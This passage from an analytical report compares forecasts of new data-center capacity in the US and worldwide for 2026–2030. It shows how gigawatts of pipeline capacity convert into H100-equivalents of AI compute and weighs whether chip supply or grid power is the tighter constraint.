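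SynMax's forecast looks the closest so far. At the pace of Goldman's 13 GW, the year's total would be 14 to 16 GW, depending on whether the data run to the end of October or to late November. Reaching 18 GW would take another 5 GW by the end of December, and reaching 21 GW would take 8 GW. Operators may well bring a lot of capacity online at the end of the year, but 8 GW is nearly as much as the US added in all of 2025. SemiAnalysis's forecast could still prove about right if its 21 GW is facility power and Goldman's figure is IT capacity.

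### Forecasts for 2027 and later

In October, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast in *Datacenters 2027* that the world would add more than 50 GW of data center capacity in 2027, about as much as they say existed worldwide at the end of 2024. They were responding to the investor Brad Gerstner, who had called an earlier SemiAnalysis figure of 43 GW too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW.

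Their main evidence is satellite images of 40 campuses, with more than 24 GW due in 2027 between them. Most of these campuses are more than half complete, with outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. If they open on time, they alone will almost reach Gerstner's figure, and SemiAnalysis says several hundred other sites are at an advanced stage. Gerstner's guess would be right only if sites already well along were seriously delayed.

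The case for the other half of the 50 GW depends on data that is harder for outsiders to check. SemiAnalysis cites record construction starts by US hyperscalers and binding leases worth slightly under $1 trillion signed so far in 2026. It puts total capacity under construction at 60 GW. If that figure is worldwide, as the article's subject suggests, it is lower than JLL's count for North America alone. Different units may again explain part of the conflict, because SemiAnalysis normally uses IT power, and 60 GW of IT capacity needs about 78 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.3. JLL may also be counting phases on which SemiAnalysis sees no work yet.

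SynMax's data suggest that less US capacity will open in 2027 than the 36.3 GW in Goldman's May schedule. By July 2026, SynMax had found just under 35 GW of projects that had cleared land since April 2025, which it called the ceiling for everything opening from 2025 to 2027. With 14 to 16 GW of that opening in 2026, no more than about 20 GW would be left for 2027. But the ceiling could rise, because a project that cleared its land in the second half of 2026 could still open in 2027 if it took 12 to 18 months to build. The amount of land cleared between July and December 2026 will be a good early test of the higher forecasts.

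Goldman expects 52 GW of new US capacity in 2028, 36% of it in Virginia and Texas. Builders have not started on about half of the 52 GW. They still have time, but according to BNEF, the risk to a project has historically narrowed only once construction begins. Goldman also warns of further delays and cancellations from local opposition and policy changes.

SemiAnalysis forecasts 84 GW in the US for 2030. This must be the amount added in that year rather than a running total, because the same article forecasts that sales of on-site power equipment for data centers will pass 50 GW a year by 2029. Growth at a steady rate from 21 GW in 2026 to that level would add about 236 GW over five years, five times what the country had at the end of 2025. Synergy's firm pipeline averages about 15 GW a year. BNEF expects total US data center demand of 118 GW in 2030, even after raising its forecast by 52%.

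Power supply is the weakest part of the SemiAnalysis forecast. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the US grid gains barely 15 GW a year of capacity that planners can count on at peak demand, which data centers must share with all other users. They therefore expect well over half of new data centers to generate their own power from 2028. Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers, but BloombergNEF found target start-up dates for only 56% of that capacity.

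## How pipeline figures are turned into projections of AI compute

Pipeline figures measure electrical capacity, while forecasts of AI progress usually need an amount of computing. To get from one to the other, an analyst works through a chain of factors:

AI compute = pipeline capacity × share delivered on time × share used for AI ÷ power per chip × computing power per chip.

The result is usually given in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The two chip factors are the most reliable, because manufacturers publish power ratings and peak speeds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and data centers, takes the H100's peak speed in its *Methodology* from Nvidia's data sheet, which lists 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

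The share of planned capacity that will be delivered is an assumption. For proposals over 100 MW, Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) assumes that developers will build half and that half of those will reach their planned power, so 25% of all the planned power will be in use. This excludes power used at sites that are built but fall short of their plans, so 25% is closer to a floor than a central estimate. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) expects the world to add over 100 GW in five years and puts announcements at over 200 GW, which implies a share of about half. Both rates apply to announcements and would be too low for buildings already under construction.

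The share used for AI is also an estimate, and it depends on whether it covers all data centers or only new ones. Patel and colleagues expected AI to use about 42% of the world's critical IT power by 2026 but to account for 90% of the growth since 2023. Pipeline capacity is new, so the higher share is the better choice.

### Chips per gigawatt

An H100 is rated at 700 W. Patel and colleagues add about 575 W for its share of the server's processors, memory and networking. Storage, management servers and switches bring the total to 1,389 W of critical IT power per chip, so 1 GW of IT capacity holds

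1,000,000,000 W ÷ 1,389 W ≈ 720,000 chips.

If the gigawatt is the size of the utility connection and the PUE is 1.25, only 800 MW reaches the IT equipment, enough for about 576,000 chips instead of 720,000. The allowance for equipment outside the servers matters less. Epoch AI uses 14%, while the figures from Patel and colleagues work out to 9%. Using 14% would reduce the 720,000 to about 690,000.

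Newer chips use more power. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) puts the cost of renting 1 GW of Nvidia's GB300 systems at around $12 billion a year, or $3 per chip per hour. A chip rented all year costs $26,280, so the gigawatt must hold about 457,000 chips, each using nearly 2.2 kW. If that gigawatt counts only IT power, a 1 GW utility connection would support about 365,000 chips at a PUE of 1.25.

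A gigawatt can power fewer of the newer chips than of the older ones, but the newer chips provide more computing in total. The table shows Epoch AI's December 2026 estimates for the five largest sites it tracks. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1.18 million |
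| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 0.79 million |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1.24 million |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1.14 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1.21 million |

Four of the five sites provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, two-thirds more than a site using only H100s would. New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, provides only slightly more than an H100 site would. A projection that ignores who owns each site could therefore be off by half.

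### A year in which a third of the capacity is late

SemiAnalysis's forecast of 50 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2027 already allows for some delays. The table shows what happens if a third of it is late anyway, or if the 50 GW is facility power rather than IT power. It assumes that 90% of the capacity is for AI, that each gigawatt of IT power provides 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and that the PUE is 1.25.

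| Case | IT power for AI | H100-equivalents added in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GW of IT power, all on time | 45 GW | 54 million |
| 50 GW of IT power, a third late | 30 GW | 36 million |
| 50 GW of facility power, all on time | 36 GW | 43 million |
| 50 GW of facility power, a third late | 24 GW | 29 million |

The delay alone lowers the year's projection by 18 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimates for all AI chips sold through 2025. Correcting for both the delay and the confusion over units cuts the original projection by almost half.

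A forecast for the end of 2028 would change much less, since most of the late buildings would be open by then, probably with better chips. The figure of 1.2 million per gigawatt may be too low even for 2027, because Nvidia has started shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, according to Epoch AI.

### Epoch AI's count of sites

Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of individual AI data centers. Its analysts usually count the cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to estimate the IT power. They then infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. When a company discloses its chips, they use that more reliable information instead.

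Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Its model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling at Google's Omaha site, which almost exactly matched a permit. But its first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 GW, because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. By early December it covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, 20.4 GW of facility power, and an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%).

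If the untracked sites get as much computing from each watt as the tracked ones, these figures imply about 34 GW of IT power for AI worldwide, with a range of 20 to 52 GW. The true figure may be toward the upper end because Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the untracked sites probably have older chips that need more power for the same work.

Epoch AI also tracks the record for the largest single site. Since mid-2024, the power record has doubled every ten months and the compute record every seven. Each year, power grew by a factor of 2^(12/10), or about 2.3, and compute by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. Dividing compute growth by power growth gives a gain in compute per watt of about 43% a year.

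That gain is uncertain. When Epoch AI varied its data to reflect likely errors, growth in the compute record ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, and at the low end nearly all of the growth would come from power. The compute and power figures also aren't independent, because Epoch AI calculates most sites' compute from their power and the efficiency of the chips it assumes they have. The simpler comparison between H100s and the newest Nvidia sites gives a slower gain of about 25% a year since mid-2024.

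Total AI compute can grow at a different rate from the records, but Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it had also grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the amount sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to match. Over three years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies compute by about 36, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by about 16.

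Measured growth also depends on the unit. H100-equivalents measure peak 8-bit arithmetic, but running AI agents also depends on other hardware features. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for this work grew 4.6 times while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

### SemiAnalysis's 2024 forecast

In March 2024, Patel and colleagues forecast that demand for critical IT power would rise from 49 GW in 2023 to 96 GW by 2026, of which AI would use about 40 GW. They disputed the International Energy Agency's forecast for AI in 2026, which was equivalent to about 10 GW, and expected AI to pass that level by early 2025.

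The AI forecast has held up well. The 34 GW implied by Epoch AI's sites is slightly below it, and 40 GW is well within the range. Chip sales give a higher figure. Aigazine's *AI data center power hits 30 GW* reports Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 GW, including cooling, based on the rated power of chips sold through the end of 2025. At a PUE of 1.3, that is about 23 GW of IT power. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says data center power requirements have roughly doubled every year. At that rate, IT power would reach about 46 GW by the end of 2026. The IEA's figure was too low by a factor of three or more.

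The forecast for all data centers is harder to judge, because estimates of existing capacity range from about 60 GW to the JLL figure of 103 GW quoted in Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026). SemiAnalysis's own figures are also hard to reconcile. The firm's forecast growth of 25% a year from 49 GW would have given about 61 GW at the end of 2024, but in October 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described 50 GW as essentially the whole world market up to that point. Either growth in 2024 was slower than forecast, or the firm has since lowered its baseline.

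Adding estimated growth in 2025 and 2026 to a starting total of 50 GW gives a rough world total of 88 GW at the end of 2026. North America added about 9 GW in 2025, and SynMax forecasts around 15 GW for the US in 2026. If these are 63% of the world's additions, the share Knight Frank expects for North America, the world would add about 38 GW over the two years. The resulting total is 8% below SemiAnalysis's forecast, a small difference given how loosely the inputs fit together. That forecast was also for the power that chips would need, and Patel and colleagues warned that construction might not keep up.

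### AI forecasts that rely on power

In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI used permits and construction progress to predict when five US sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The last column below shows its December 2026 estimates converted using its default ratios of facility to IT power (1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others).

| Site | Predicted to pass 1 GW | Facility power, December 2026 |
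|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | about 1,240 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | about 1,740 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, in Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline) | about 760 MW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | about 810 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | about 1,150 MW |

Three of the five have passed 1 GW, at least one of them later than predicted. In April, Colossus 2 had 560,000 H100-equivalents, well under half of what it has now, so it was probably still below 1 GW two months after the predicted date. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta would be short of 1 GW even at the higher ratio. Epoch AI's compute prediction was more accurate. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the site now has slightly more than that.

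Expected completion dates for larger projects have also moved. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Wisconsin campus to be fully operational by September 2027. A year later, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2028. The same list gives 2028 as the completion date for Oracle's New Mexico campus, at 1,750 MW, while SemiAnalysis does not expect that site until 2029. At 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the choice of date determines whether a projection counts about 2.1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 or 2029.

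In a longer-range projection quoted by Human Progress, Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI supercomputer will need 9 GW in 2030 if power requirements keep doubling every year. Halving that figure for each year before the start of 2030 gives about 1.1 GW for late 2026. Colossus 2 is already above that, although the whole site may not operate as a single supercomputer. Ostrovsky projects from current trends that US AI data centers will reach 100 GW by the end of the decade. BloombergNEF expects US data centers of every kind to reach 118 GW in 2030, so the two forecasts are compatible only if AI accounts for most of the total.

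Construction time can also limit how fast projected capacity grows. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which Europe raises its share of world AI compute from 5% to 15% by 2031. Even if Europe decided to do this in 2026, most of the extra capacity would not open until 2030 or 2031. The fastest builders may need less time, since Epoch AI found that large US sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. But that range excludes the time spent securing land, power and permits.

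### Whether chips or buildings set the limit

All of these calculations assume that operators can fill their buildings with chips. If they can't get enough, some of the capacity will go unused and the projection will be too high.

SemiAnalysis shifted its emphasis in 2026, when *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argued that the industry had moved from a shortage of power to a shortage of chips. It identified the main constraint as TSMC's N3 manufacturing process, which Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD were all moving to. According to a March summary in The Decoder, *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, AI would take about 86% of N3 capacity by 2027, and TSMC would be unable to meet demand for at least two more years. High-bandwidth memory was also scarce, because it needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory.

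By October, SemiAnalysis thought chips were easier to get than powered space, but that this could reverse by 2028 and leave too many data centers, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report *SemiAnalysis：现在GPU过剩，2028年数据中心就过剩了*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues similarly warn, alongside their 50 GW forecast, that memory and processor chips may become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028.

Morgan Stanley estimates that by 2028 US developers will be short of about a third of the power needed for the chips it expects manufacturers to sell, as 卜 reports in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*. AI companies already hold nearly $350 billion of assets that they have not put into use. The IEA also sees grids as a tighter limit than chips, according to Morales (2026) in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW.

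The evidence for a power shortage is stronger for now, because lack of power is already delaying projects, while the chip shortage is a forecast for 2027–28. Projections for 2028 based on chip sales will be too high if Morgan Stanley is right about power, and those based on the pipeline will be too high if SemiAnalysis is right about chips. A careful projection would calculate compute separately from chip supply and from buildings, then use the lower result for each year.

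Chip upgrades complicate both methods. BloombergNEF suggests that operators short of space could replace old chips in existing buildings with Nvidia's latest. Replacing H100s with chips that provide 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt would raise a site's compute by two-thirds without adding capacity to the pipeline.

### Total compute and the largest training run

If total compute doubles, the largest training run may not double, because many companies share the total. In March 2026, the largest site had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.4% of the 20.2 million that manufacturers had sold through 2025. Several companies may also share one site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2.

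Developers also spend most of their compute on work other than final training runs. Ostrovsky reports that these runs made up less than 25% of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments and models the companies never released. Serving users takes additional compute.

The amount of compute used in a training run also depends on how long the run lasts. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training runs at around 10^26 operations. If all of Colossus 2 were used for one run at 40% of its peak speed, it would perform about 1.2 × 10^21 operations a second and finish a run of that size in about a day. Over 90 days it could perform about 9 × 10^27 operations, roughly 90 times as many. The largest sites could therefore support much larger runs, and how developers choose to use their compute matters at least as much as how much of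 it exists.

A training run can also exceed the capacity of a single site, because developers can connect several campuses. Epoch AI says this is uncommon and has so far been demonstrated only below the frontier. In November 2025, it estimated that the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if trends held. It does not expect any site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so a run of that size would require either several connected campuses or one of the next giant sites to open on time.
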